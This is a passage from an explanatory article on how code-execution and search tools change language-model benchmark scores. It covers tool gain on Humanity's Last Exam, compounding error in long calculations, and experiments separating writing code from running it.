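# Testing language models with and without code execution: when tools help and when they change the task

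## The two test conditions and what the gap between them measures

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Developers and outside researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and publish the percentage each model gets right. Some evaluators let the model only write text, while others also let it call outside programs as it works, such as a calculator, a Python interpreter or a search engine. The same model can score quite differently on the same questions under these two conditions.

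In the text-only condition, the model answers using only the text it generates, including any reasoning it writes before its answer, however long. No external program or source contributes to that text. In the tool condition, the model gets the same question and may also call tools. The evaluator needs to name the tools because the term "tool condition" is vague otherwise.

Both conditions need a harness, the software that gives the model its prompt, runs any tool calls, returns the results and enforces limits. In a text-only test, the harness only has to send a question and collect a reply. With tools, it does much more, and its design can affect the score.

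### One question in both conditions

Asked "What is 7,849 × 6,173?" in the text-only condition, a model might split the second number into 6,000 + 100 + 70 + 3 and write out four partial products: 47,094,000, 784,900, 549,430 and 23,547. It then adds them to get the correct answer, 48,451,877. The model has to generate every digit of this working itself, and nothing outside the model checks any of them. If it had written 548,430 for the third product, the sum would have been 48,450,877, which looks just as plausible.

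In the tool condition, the harness sends the same question with a description of a Python tool. The model first writes a thought, a line of text noting that the question needs exact multiplication and that Python can do it. It then writes an action, `print(7849 * 6173)`, and stops generating. The harness detects the action, runs the code and appends the output, 48451877, to the text. The model runs again on this longer text, writes a second thought noting that the output is the product and nothing remains to be done, and submits 48,451,877 as its last action. The harness then ends the loop.

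The interpreter did the arithmetic here, but the model still had to turn the question into the right expression. If it had typed 6137 instead of 6173, Python would have evaluated that expression correctly and returned 48,169,313, which is not the answer to the original question.

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced this cycle of thought, action and result, which people still call a ReAct loop (from "reasoning" and "acting"). At step $t$ the model has a context $c_t$, meaning everything that has appeared so far, and it picks an action from a set $A$ of moves that reach the outside world. Yao and colleagues enlarged that set to $A \cup L$, where $L$ is the space of all language. A thought is an element of $L$ that brings back nothing from outside and only lengthens the context for the next step to $c_{t+1} = (c_t, \text{thought})$. An action from $A$ also lengthens the context,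 but it adds an observation that the model did not write. The text-only condition is the case where $A$ contains a single move, giving the final answer.

The original question-answering experiments used Wikipedia rather than Python. The model, Google's PaLM-540B, could search for an article and receive its first five sentences, look up the next sentence on the page that contained a given string, or finish with an answer. It learned the format from a handful of worked examples in the prompt. For the text-only comparison, Yao and colleagues deleted the actions and observations from the same examples and left only the reasoning, so the two conditions were very closely matched. Replacing Wikipedia with a Python interpreter changes what the model gets back but keeps the same loop of reasoning, actions and observations.

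It is less clear how much the loop itself contributes. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributed the method's success on planning tasks, such as the text-based household game AlfWorld, to the close resemblance between the examples in the prompt and the test problem, rather than to interleaving thoughts with actions. Trivial changes to the examples, such as synonyms, could disrupt performance. A score from a ReAct harness therefore depends partly on the prompt. The usual remedy is to hold the harness fixed. In *VAKRA*, Naik, Murthi and colleagues (2026) tested models on answering questions by querying databases and document collections. They ran every model in the same ReAct harness so that differences in score would reflect the models.

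### Tool gain

Tool gain is accuracy in the tool condition minus accuracy in the text-only condition on the same questions:

$$G = \text{accuracy}_{\text{tools}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{text-only}}$$

The gap can be negative. In 2022, Yao and colleagues tested a model with a Wikipedia tool and with reasoning alone. On FEVER, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia, it scored 60.9% with the tool and 56.3% without it, a gap of 4.6 points. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two or more Wikipedia passages, it scored 27.4% with the tool and 29.4% without it, a gap of −2.0 points.

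The tool removed one kind of mistake and introduced others, and the −2.0 is the net effect. The researchers sampled correct and incorrect answers from each method and sorted them by hand. Invented facts or reasoning steps accounted for 56% of the text-only failures and none of the failures with the tool. But reasoning errors made up 47% of the failures with the tool, against 16% without it. In some of the failures with the tool, the model kept repeating the same thought and action. Another 23% of the failures with the tool came from searches that returned nothing useful.

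Any gain from a tool is a net figure. A gain of five percentage points on a thousand questions could mean that the tool corrected fifty wrong answers and changed no right ones, or that it corrected two hundred and made a hundred and fifty right answers wrong. Distinguishing these cases requires question-by-question results as well as the two overall percentages.

### What "with tools" covers

Evaluators use the phrase "with tools" for arrangements that differ a great deal in what they let in:

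- A calculator takes an arithmetic expression and returns a number. The model still has to know every fact the question depends on and set up the sum itself.
- Python without a network connection can do everything a calculator can, and it can also run simulations, search through millions of cases, solve equations and process any files in the test environment. It still cannot look anything up outside that environment, although its installed libraries may carry some data of their own.
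- Python plus web search adds whatever other people have published, which may include the fact the model was missing, a worked solution to a similar problem, or the answer itself.

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions, some with images. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) presented it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* as a test at the frontier of human knowledge, after models had passed 90% on older benchmarks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview reports 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with tools, a gain of 7.9 points, or a net of roughly 200 questions.

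The 7.9-point gap does not isolate the effect of letting the model run code, because the tool condition also included web search, a tool for fetching web pages, and "programmatic tool calling", in which the model's code can itself call other tools. Context compaction was also included, which condenses earlier work so that the model can keep going, here up to three million tokens per question. Anthropic blocked known sources that discuss the exam and marked answers wrong where a review confirmed that the model had retrieved them from such sources. This addresses copied answers, but it does not separate questions the model settled by computing something from those it settled by finding the relevant paper. Crediting any part of the gap to code would require a further run with Python and no search.

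Anthropic reported Mythos Preview's scores with and without tools on three benchmarks of image understanding. The tools were a Python sandbox with image-analysis libraries and a function for cropping images, with no search engine. Scores rose from 79.7% to 89.0% on FigQA, which asks about figures in biology papers, and from 86.1% to 93.2% on CharXiv Reasoning, which asks about charts. On ScreenSpot-Pro, where the task is to locate a small element in a screenshot, the score rose from 79.5% to 92.8%. Code execution may not explain all of these gains. The targets in ScreenSpot-Pro take up less than 0.1% of the screen on average, so much of the gain there probably comes from zooming in.

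### Paired scores on Humanity's Last Exam

Several developers have published both scores for the exam. R&D World (2026) collected them for Claude Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from the companies' own documents. A web summary of the Mythos Preview results, titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, lists both scores for three slightly older models. The last column below shows the difference between the two scores.

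| Model | Without tools (%) | With tools (%) | Tool gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.0 | 53.1 | 13.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8 | 52.1 | 12.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4 | 52.2 | 10.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8 | 57.9 | 8.1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8 | 64.7 | 7.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.4 | 51.4 | 7.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0 | 64.5 | 5.5 |

The choice of condition can change which model looks better. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is 4.4 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 without tools and 1.7 points behind with them. Mythos 5 scored 2.2 points higher than Mythos Preview without tools. With tools it scored 0.2 points lower, a difference small enough to call a tie.

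Apart from Gemini, the gain also shrinks as the text-only score rises. This is partly because a model that already answers 59% correctly has fewer wrong answers left for a tool to fix. Stronger models may also know more of what weaker ones have to look up, though we can't tell that from these totals. Comparisons between companies call for some caution because each developer chooses its own harness and tools.

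The newest models are missing from the table because their launch tables give only one of the two scores. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 9, 2026) describes the two models as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, reports exam scores only with tools: 74.2% for Fable 5.2, 57.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and none for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the same 57.2%, also only with tools.

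Fable 5.2's 74.2% is 9.7 points above the tool-condition score of Mythos 5 from June. Without a text-only score for Fable 5.2, a reader cannot tell whether the newer model has better knowledge and reasoning, is better at searching and computing, or ran in a better harness.

The labels can also be misleading. On Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*, "text-only" refers to the 2,158 exam questions without images, and every ranked system has tools. The leaderboard lists Kimi K2.6 Thinking, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, at 54.0% on the full exam and 55.5% on the "text-only" subset, both with tools.

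### The construct behind the score

Whether a tool makes a test more or less valid depends on the construct, the ability that the test's designers want to measure. The Python run above does not measure a model's own skill at long multiplication. The text-only run does, but it is misleading if the designers want to know whether a user with an ordinary assistant will get the right product.

Humanity's Last Exam was meant to consist of questions that have clear, checkable answers and "cannot be quickly answered via internet retrieval", according to the description reproduced in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*. This suggests that the exam was intended to measure expert knowledge and reasoning, which the text-only condition does fairly directly. A model that spends up to three million tokens searching, reading and computing is doing something closer to research. That is also worth measuring,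 and arguably more useful, but a higher score with tools need not mean that the model can work out more unaided.

BrowseComp tests whether a system can find obscure information on the open web, so the run with tools is the main test. Anthropic also ran Mythos Preview with no tools and no written-out thinking, to estimate how many answers the model might have memorised from its training data. It scored 24.0%, against 86.9% with tools. Some of the correct responses contained real deduction, so 24.0% overstates how much it memorised. The score without tools is useful for checking the benchmark, but it doesn't show much about how well the model can search the web.

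### A tool offered and a tool used

In most tool conditions, the model can call the tool but does not have to. It may recall the answer or calculate it without running any code. Tool gain then measures the effect of making the tool available, whether or not the model uses it.

The difference can be large. Let $u$ be the share of questions on which the model calls the tool, $d_1$ the average change in accuracy on those questions, and $d_0$ the average change on the rest. Then

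$$G = u \, d_1 + (1 - u) \, d_0$$

Suppose a model calls Python on a fifth of the questions, gains 30 points on those, and performs as before on the others. The tool gain is 0.2 × 30 = 6 points. The 6-point figure is useful for deciding whether to switch the tool on for everyday use, while the 30-point figure shows how much Python helps on the problems where the model uses it. Medical statisticians face the same choice when some patients in a trial never take the drug. They use the term "intention to treat" for comparing patients by original assignment, which corresponds to the 6-point figure.

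We also can't assume that $d_0$ is zero. The tool description lengthens the prompt, and a model that expects to have an interpreter may reason differently even when it doesn't call it. Dropping the questions without a tool call doesn't isolate the tool's general effect either, because the model selected the questions that remain, and it presumably uses Python on questions of a particular kind.

Models differ a lot in how often they use the same tools. In the fixed harness of Naik and colleagues, models averaged between 1.7 and 5.5 tool calls on questions designed around tools. More calls did not mean better results. GPT-5.5 had the highest overall score, 50.1%, with an average of 3.7 calls, while the model that averaged 5.5 scored 37.1%. Usage probably varies at least as much on a general exam, where many questions need no tool at all. Tool gains are much easier to interpret when reported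 with how often the model called each tool.

### Where a gap can come from

At least four things can separate the two scores. The first is offloading, in which the model specifies a calculation and an interpreter carries it out exactly. The second is imported information, which can be a missing fact, a dataset or, in the worst case, the benchmark's own answer. The third is protocol overhead, which lowers the tool score. It is the accuracy a model loses through the format and turn-taking of tool calls, regardless of what the tool returns, as in the repetitive loops on HotpotQA. (Grading can lower the tool score too. Anthropic replaced an earlier grading model that sometimes produced malformed verdicts, particularly on long tool transcripts.) The fourth is extra budget, since a tool condition often allows the model more tokens, turns, time and money per question. Extra budget can raise scores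 even without tools. On FEVER, Yao and colleagues raised the reasoning-only score from 56.3% to 60.4% by sampling 21 answers to each claim and taking the majority, which came within half a point of the model's score with Wikipedia.

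## Why running code beats working it out in text

Offloading, one of the four sources, means that the interpreter does the calculation instead of the model. When a model works through a long calculation in text, it can make a mistake at any step, and a single mistake usually makes the answer wrong. An interpreter runs the steps without these mistakes, so the model only has to write a correct program.

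### Compounding error

Suppose a calculation has $n$ steps, each using the result of the one before, and a model gets each step right with probability $p$. If errors are independent and the model never corrects one, the chance that every step is right is $p^n$. At 99.9% accuracy per step, a model would complete 1,000 steps without an error only about 37% of the time ($0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$).

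| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% | about 0 |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearranged the formula to give the number of steps a model can complete at a chosen success rate $s$:

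$$H_s(p) \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing a calculation of about 69 steps correctly. At 99.9% accuracy per step, it has the same chance with about 693 steps. Cutting the error rate tenfold therefore makes the feasible calculation about ten times longer, although it would barely improve results on questions with only a few steps.

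Python makes no random slips over the same 1,000 steps. Its integer arithmetic is exact at any size, and it rounds decimal fractions by fixed rules. The program can still be wrong. A ten-line loop has far fewer places for a mistake than 1,000 lines of written working, but a mistake inside the loop affects every pass through it.

The formula is only a rough guide to how models behave. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) traces its familiar form to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who in 2023 applied it to every token a model writes, and disputes the assumption that errors are independent. Experiments by Sinha and colleagues also count against that assumption. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with integers between −99 and 99, then named one word at a time and asked for the running total. The models did not have to plan or recall anything, and nearly all of them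 got the first step right almost every time. Yet when they answered without written reasoning, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being correct within 15 turns. A constant accuracy of about 95% per step would produce that decline, but the model started well above 95%, so its accuracy must have fallen along the way.

The models' own mistakes were part of the cause. When the researchers planted more errors in a model's earlier answers, its accuracy at turn 100 dropped further. Larger models had the same problem, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

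Written reasoning also lets a model take many more steps in one reply. When given a list of words to add up at once, GPT-5 could handle 2,176 of them with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5's result would correspond to about 99.99% accuracy per step if that accuracy were constant. These models are from 2025, and newer ones can presumably go further. In Python, the same single line of code can do the task for a list of any length.

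*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long tasks, calls the assumption that errors are independent "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". It offers an alternative in which runs tend either to go fine or to derail completely, and researchers can't yet reliably predict which will happen.

Language models can also avoid compounding errors without an interpreter. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) demonstrates this on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs one disk at a time. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. The method gives each move to a separate model call and repeats the call until one answer leads the others by a set number of votes. It completed more than a million steps without an error, but it needed at least a million model calls for a problem that a short program can solve.

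### Writing the program or running it

A model given Python writes its method as code instead of prose, and an interpreter then runs the code. Writing code might help even without the interpreter, since it makes the model name its quantities and spell out every operation.

Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL*, made an early attempt to separate the benefit of writing code from the benefit of running it. They had OpenAI's Codex model write a Python program for each problem and passed the program to an interpreter. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, this solved 72.0%, against 65.6% for reasoning in prose. When the model had to write the program and give the result itself, the solve rate fell to 23.2%, close to the 19.7% it got when it answered with no working. This comparison put the model at a disadvantage, because the worked examples in the prompt apparently went straight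 from the program to the answer, leaving it little room to trace what the code would do.

Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, ran a much better controlled version with three routes from question to answer:

- Route 1 reasons in natural language, and the prompt forbids code.
- Route 2 writes a Python program, then simulates it step by step in text and gives the result.
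- Route 3 takes the exact program from route 2 and runs it in Python.

Routes 1 and 2 differ in how the model expresses its method, but in both the model carries out every step itself. Routes 2 and 3 use the same code and differ only in how it is executed.

The researchers tested six models on 1,113 instances of 40 algorithmic tasks, including arithmetic, sorting, string matching, geometry, graph problems and optimisation. Each model attempted every instance by all three routes with three random seeds, giving 20,034 three-way comparisons. Route 1 scored 17.21%, route 2 scored 17.37% and route 3 scored 48.84%.

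Switching from prose to code therefore made a difference of 0.15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.30 to +0.61. Running the code instead of simulating it added 31.47 points, with an interval from 29.20 to 33.71. The first interval includes zero and leaves room for only a very small effect either way. All six models showed the same pattern:

| Model | Prose (%) | Simulated code (%) | Executed code (%) |
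|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.3 | 23.6 | 47.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.7 | 20.5 | 50.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.5 | 18.1 | 51.8 |
| Codestral 2508 | 15.0 | 15.8 | 52.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.1 | 12.9 | 49.1 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 12.7 | 13.2 | 42.1 |

Running code also changes how the models rank. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranks first when the models work in prose but second to last when they run code, while Codestral, a model built for programming, rises from fourth to first.

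The gain from execution varied widely between tasks. On the six tasks that Tong and colleagues class as NP-hard, meaning they have no known fast general method, accuracy rose from 16.8% with simulation to 69.7% with execution. Those tasks make up about a third of the instances and account for more than half of the overall gain. On ten other tasks, including some sorting and scheduling problems, all three routes scored zero. Python can sort a list, so those zeros probably reflect how the tasks specified or checked their answers.

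### When execution wins

Tong and colleagues also worked out when running a program should beat simulating it. Let $C$ be the event that the program gives the right answer when run, $e_C$ the chance that the model's simulation goes wrong even though the program is right, and $r$ the chance that the model answers correctly even though the program is wrong or crashes. Then

$$\text{accuracy}_{\text{run}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{simulate}} = P(C)\,e_C - (1 - P(C))\,r$$

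Only execution succeeded in 33.08% of cases, and only simulation succeeded in 1.61%. The difference is the 31.47-point gain from execution.

Dividing these figures by how often the code was right or wrong gives the two rates. The program was right 48.84% of the time, so when the model traced a correct program in text, it got the wrong answer about 68% of the time ($e_C$). When the program was wrong, the model still reached the right answer about 3% of the time ($r$). If both rates stayed the same, simulation would beat running the code only when the model's programs were right less than about 4% of the time. The 3% may overstate how often simulation rescues a faulty program, since the model can ignore the program and answer directly from the question.

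Most of the errors that remained after execution were the model's own mistakes. About 70% of the failed programs ran but returned a wrong answer, and the rest had syntax errors, crashed or ran out of time. Route 3 allowed only one attempt, but a model in a ReAct loop would get the error message and could try again, so a normal tool condition might score somewhat higher than 48.84%.

Several features of the experiment limit how far the result generalizes. Most of the six models were small, and none was a frontier model in 2026. All three routes required answers in a fixed JSON format, which may have hurt the text routes more by discouraging long step-by-step reasoning. Every task had an algorithmic solution and a checkable answer, the kind of task where an interpreter should help most.

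The gap looks smaller for stronger models. On a subset of 350 instances, GPT-5.4 scored 42.6% in prose, 41.4% with simulation and 54.0% with execution. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 52.7%, 73.4% and 77.5%, but these figures are unreliable because they are based on only 330, 158 and 138 answers respectively. If missing answers counted as wrong, Opus would score 49.7%, 33.1% and 30.6%, putting execution last. GPT-5.4 would still do best with execution, at 50.0%. These results are therefore weak evidence of how much execution helps frontier models and, for Opus, of whether it helps.

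The finding that code and prose are equally good ways to express a method is also less secure than the main result suggests. Tong and colleagues support it with a proof that assumes prose has all the irrelevant variation of code plus some extra, such as paraphrase. This assumption almost immediately implies that code can't be worse. They also translated programs back into prose and gave the translation to a model as its reasoning. Across the models they tested, the difference from the model's own prose was not statistically significant. But Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse with the translation at every setting they reported, by 4.5 to 13.3 points. The translation probably lost something, though the loss was small compared with the 31-point effect of execution.

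Training can improve a model's ability to simulate code. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) recorded real programs line by line as they ran, and had a language model turn the records into plain English explanations. Training on these explanations raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's score from 48.5% to 75.5% on a test of predicting what short Python functions return. In the decision model, this kind of training lowers $e_C$, which reduces the advantage of a real interpreter. However, the researchers excluded program runs with more than 10,000 recorded events, so the results don't show that models can trace very long computations.

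### What a tool puts within reach

The three-route experiment measures how often execution helps. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, tried to prove that it lets a model solve problems it otherwise could not. They describe an attempt at a question as a trajectory $y$, meaning the full text the model produces for a prompt $x$, along with any tool output. The support of a model is the set of trajectories it has some chance of producing:

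$$\text{supp}(p) = \{\, y : p(y \mid x) > 0 \,\}$$

Lin and Xu start from an earlier theorem about reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct answers. According to the theorem, this training can make a trajectory more or less likely but can't add one that the model had no chance of producing before. Lin and Xu argue that giving the model a tool can add such trajectories.

Taken literally, support isn't a very useful measure. A language model assigns some minute probability to nearly any string of text, including the correct proof of any theorem. Lin and Xu therefore also use a threshold version, the empirical support $\text{supp}_\varepsilon(p)$, which contains only trajectories with a probability of at least $\varepsilon$. Their theorem is that for some $\varepsilon > 0$ and some family of problems,

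$$\text{supp}_\varepsilon(q_{\text{text}}) \subset \text{supp}_\varepsilon(p_{\text{tool}})$$

where $q_{\text{text}}$ is the text-only model, $p_{\text{tool}}$ is the same model with a tool, and the inclusion is strict. In words, the model with the tool can reach everything the text-only model can, and something more.

The proof has two parts. For the first, they note that a model with a tool can always decline to use it, and so can still produce any text-only trajectory. For the second, they imagine a problem whose solution requires the output of a random oracle. This is a theoretical black box that returns a random string of $m$ bits for each new input and repeats the same string if it gets the same input again. A model that can call the oracle gets the string for certain. A text-only model has to guess, so

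$$q_{\text{text}}(y^* \mid x) = p_{\text{tool}}(y^* \mid x) \cdot 2^{-m}$$

The probability of guessing 128 bits correctly is about $3 \times 10^{-39}$. At any threshold between the two probabilities, only one of the models can reach the trajectory.

The first part has a gap because it shows that the tool model can still produce each text-only trajectory, but not that it will do so with probability above $\varepsilon$. Suppose the text-only model finds a certain solution 1% of the time. Given Python, it might spend nearly half its attempts on code and find that solution only 0.6% of the time. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.8%, adding the tool removes that solution from the empirical support.

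The random oracle is also a strange stand-in for a Python interpreter. Nobody can work out its output by reasoning, because there is no procedure to follow. It holds information that the model lacks, so it is more like a database than a calculator. Lin and Xu present it as an idealisation of cryptographic hash functions, which turn an input into a short, random-looking string. But real hash functions follow published procedures that anyone with enough patience can carry out.

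A language model can also follow an algorithm. Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, had the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, an older hash function with a 128-bit output. Tools performed the individual operations, while the model had to carry four 32-bit numbers correctly through 196 dependent calls. With one provider, 21 of the 34 runs that produced an output were exactly right. Another 71 runs, some of them aborted during development, produced no output. Pai and Xian also replaced each tool with a second copy of the model and took the majority of three answers. The two copies could still compute the hash, even though no part of the process used exact arithmetic. This isn't quite the text-only condition, because a harness passed the values between the copies, but guessing would not produce these results.

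In principle, a model can do a great deal of computation in text if it has somewhere to keep its working. The theoretical limit seems to be memory. *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* (2026) studies models with a fixed amount of internal memory. A tool that also has fixed memory adds almost nothing to what such a model can compute, while a single tool with unlimited memory lets it compute anything a computer can. The proof doesn't cover the usual chatbot design, which rereads its own growing text and so already has a scratchpad. For those models, the practical question is how much working they have room to write.

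### Why the token budget matters more

Lin and Xu's second theorem, the more useful one, states that once a problem is large enough, the strategies feasible in text are a strict subset of those feasible with a tool. A strategy here is a group of trajectories that use the same algorithm. It is feasible under a budget of $B$ tokens if the model has some chance of carrying it out in at most $B$ tokens, counting the prompt, the model's own text and everything that passes to and from the tool.

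The argument for running code is that a program stays short while working written out in text grows with the problem. A Python loop that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens, and would take about as many for ten billion. In text, each check needs its own line, so at ten tokens a line, ten million checks take 100 million tokens. Lin and Xu capped responses at 16,384 tokens in their experiments, which leaves room for about 1,600 checks at that rate. They make the same comparison for solving systems of equations, computing Fibonacci numbers and searching a network.

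A larger token budget is of limited help because errors compound. Anthropic allowed three million tokens per question on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, enough for 300,000 such steps. At 99.99% accuracy per step, the chance of getting them all right is about one in ten trillion.

Bai, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning*, found that code shortens answers. On three sets of competition mathematics, their 7-billion-parameter model with Python averaged 34.4% accuracy with 1,726 tokens per answer. Qwen3-8B, reasoning in text with a 10,000-token limit, averaged 33.0% with 9,705 tokens. A third model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, averaged 44.7% in text but used 13,831 tokens. The models were trained differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tool. It suggests that using code compares best with reasoning in text when the token budget is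 tight, and that a text-only model with a larger budget can do as well, at least on problems of this size.

The theorem depends on some assumptions that many questions don't meet:

- It compares the two models on the same algorithm, but an exam normally grades only the answer. To add the whole numbers up to ten million, a text-only model doesn't need ten million steps, since the formula $n(n+1)/2$ gives the answer in one line.
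- The program stays short only if the data does. A system of 1,000 equations in 1,000 unknowns has a million coefficients. If they appear in the prompt, both models pay for them. The saving is much larger when the data sits in a file or follows a rule that the code can generate.
- The output has to be short too. If a test wants every move of a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi in the reply, the list will overrun most budgets whether or not a program produced it. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) mentions token limits as a widely held explanation for models' failures on large versions of this puzzle.
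- The budget counts tokens and not running time. A short program can take years to finish, and about 9% of the failed programs in the three-route experiment ran out of time.

A strategy also counts as feasible if the model has any chance of carrying it out, however small, so the theorem can't predict a score.

### How far this applies to exam questions

To test the theory, Lin and Xu used reinforcement learning to train the open-weight model Qwen3-8B to use Python on mathematics problems. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. This measure suits a theory about which solutions a model can reach, because a solution with a probability far below 1 in 256 will rarely turn up in 256 attempts. On 512 of the hardest problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level collection, the model with Python solved 51.3% in one attempt, and the text-only model solved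 35.9%. With 256 attempts, they solved 82.0% and 68.4%, so the gap narrowed only from 15.4 to 13.6 percentage points.

At 256 attempts, 15.4% of the problems were solvable only with the tool and 1.8% only without it. The 1.8% could be partly chance, but the gap in the first theorem would allow for such problems. Some of the 15.4% may come from training rather than the tool. Lin and Xu trained a text-only model with the same method, but in their pass@k results they label only the tool model as trained by reinforcement learning and call the other simply Qwen3 8B.

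Two related studies had better controls. Bai and colleagues tested a single base model with and without code, before and after training with tools. At large $k$, the untrained base model did best when the prompt simply invited it to write code. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also tested a model trained separately to reason in text, and the versions with code again did better. As $k$ grew, the untrained models caught up with the trained ones or passed them. The interpreter therefore seems to widen the range of problems a model can solve, while training mostly makes the model more likely to succeed on its first attempt.

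Pass@k somewhat overstates every model's ability. Both studies used the AIME, an American mathematics contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. However, Deng and colleagues read a sample of correct answers and found valid reasoning behind most of them.

Lin and Xu claim that code execution also helps on problems that don't require heavy computation. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate each Omni-MATH problem from 1, for abstract problems that no computation could solve, to 5, for direct applications of a textbook algorithm. The tool helped most on highly rated problems, but on those rated 2.5 or below, the model with the tool still led the model without it by about 9 points at 256 attempts.

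Their examples suggest how that could happen. In one problem, the model had to count the pairs of whole numbers up to 100 for which a certain polygon can fit inside a circle. It used geometry to turn this into an equation, then wrote a program that tested all 10,000 pairs. In another, it had to find the largest constant with a given property. It used a simple case to get $\sqrt{3}$ as a candidate, checked other cases numerically in Python, and then went back to algebra for a general argument.

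The first example is heavy computation after all, though the model had to find an idea before it could compute anything. The second is different, because the code helped the model decide what to prove. A simple calculation separates the two effects. Let $q$ be the chance that the model sets a problem up correctly and $n$ the number of exact steps that follow. In text the model succeeds with probability $q\,p^n$, and with an interpreter it succeeds with probability $q$, so the gain from offloading alone is

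$$q\,(1 - p^n)$$

If $q$ is 50% and the model gets 99.9% of steps right, running code adds about 32 points on a problem with 1,000 steps and half a point on one with ten. Exploratory code can raise $q$ instead. That makes a 9-point gain on abstract problems plausible, but the evidence is thin because it rests on one model's ratings and on a comparison that may mix the effect of the tool with that of the training. A problem can also get a low rating because its standard solution is abstract, even if a brute-force search would find the answer.

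Most exam questions have far fewer than 1,000 dependent steps. On a ten-step word problem, exact arithmetic can add at most about 10 points to the score of a model that gets each step right 99% of the time, and at most one point if the model gets each step right 99.9% of the time. A question about a fact of medieval law involves no calculation at all. Running code should therefore add little to a strong model's score on a general exam, except on questions that need a long calculation, a search through many cases or a simulation.

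Running code exactly doesn't help if the problem was set up wrongly. Bai and colleagues found only marginal gains on geometry, where the hard part is usually finding the right construction. Among 960 answers from their trained model, all the code ran without errors in 60.6% of the correct answers and 36.0% of the wrong ones, so a clean run is only weak evidence that the answer is right.

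## How much code execution adds, by kind of question

If running code helps by doing exact calculation for the model, it should help more when a question's calculations get harder and nothing else changes. Gao and colleagues tested this in 2022 with program-aided prompting, the method used in their Codex experiment.

### The same word problems with bigger numbers

*Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) notes that word-problem datasets such as GSM8K combine language understanding, planning and computation, so it is hard to tell which of these failed when a model answers incorrectly. The arithmetic in GSM8K is also easy, since about half of its numbers are whole numbers from 0 to 8.

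Gao and colleagues built a harder version, GSM-Hard, by replacing one number in each question with a random whole number of up to seven digits. For example, a bakery that sold 93 loaves in the morning and 39 in the afternoon might now sell 5,206,193 in the morning, but the solver still has to add the same two quantities.

| Codex's method | GSM8K (%) | GSM-Hard (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
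| Answer with no working | 19.7 | 5.0 | −14.7 |
| Reasoning in prose | 65.6 | 23.1 | −42.5 |
| Program run in Python | 72.0 | 61.2 | −10.8 |

Python's advantage over prose rose from 6.4 points to 38.1 when the numbers in the questions were made larger. The story and the order of operations stayed the same, so most of the extra gain should come from arithmetic. To check whether the large numbers had instead confused the model's planning, Gao and colleagues compared its prose reasoning on both versions of 25 questions and found it nearly identical in 16. Putting large numbers in the prompt's worked examples didn't improve the prose results.

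The test doesn't isolate arithmetic perfectly. The reasoning changed in the other nine cases, and although Python adds large numbers as reliably as small ones, the score with Python still fell by almost 11 points. Some of the altered questions may have stopped making sense, for example if a bakery now sells more loaves than it baked.

Dividing the prose score by the Python score roughly estimates how often Codex calculated correctly once it had set a problem up. The ratio falls from 91% on the original questions to 38% on the altered ones. The estimate assumes that Codex sets problems up equally well in prose and in code, as the three-route experiment of Tong and colleagues suggests.

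Codex also improved on tasks with little arithmetic. Running a program raised its score from 73.0% to 96.7% on counting objects of one kind in a list, and from 68.8% to 90.6% on repeating words according to instructions. On word problems that need a single operation, its score rose only from 91.9% to 94.6%.

### New problems with five sets of tools

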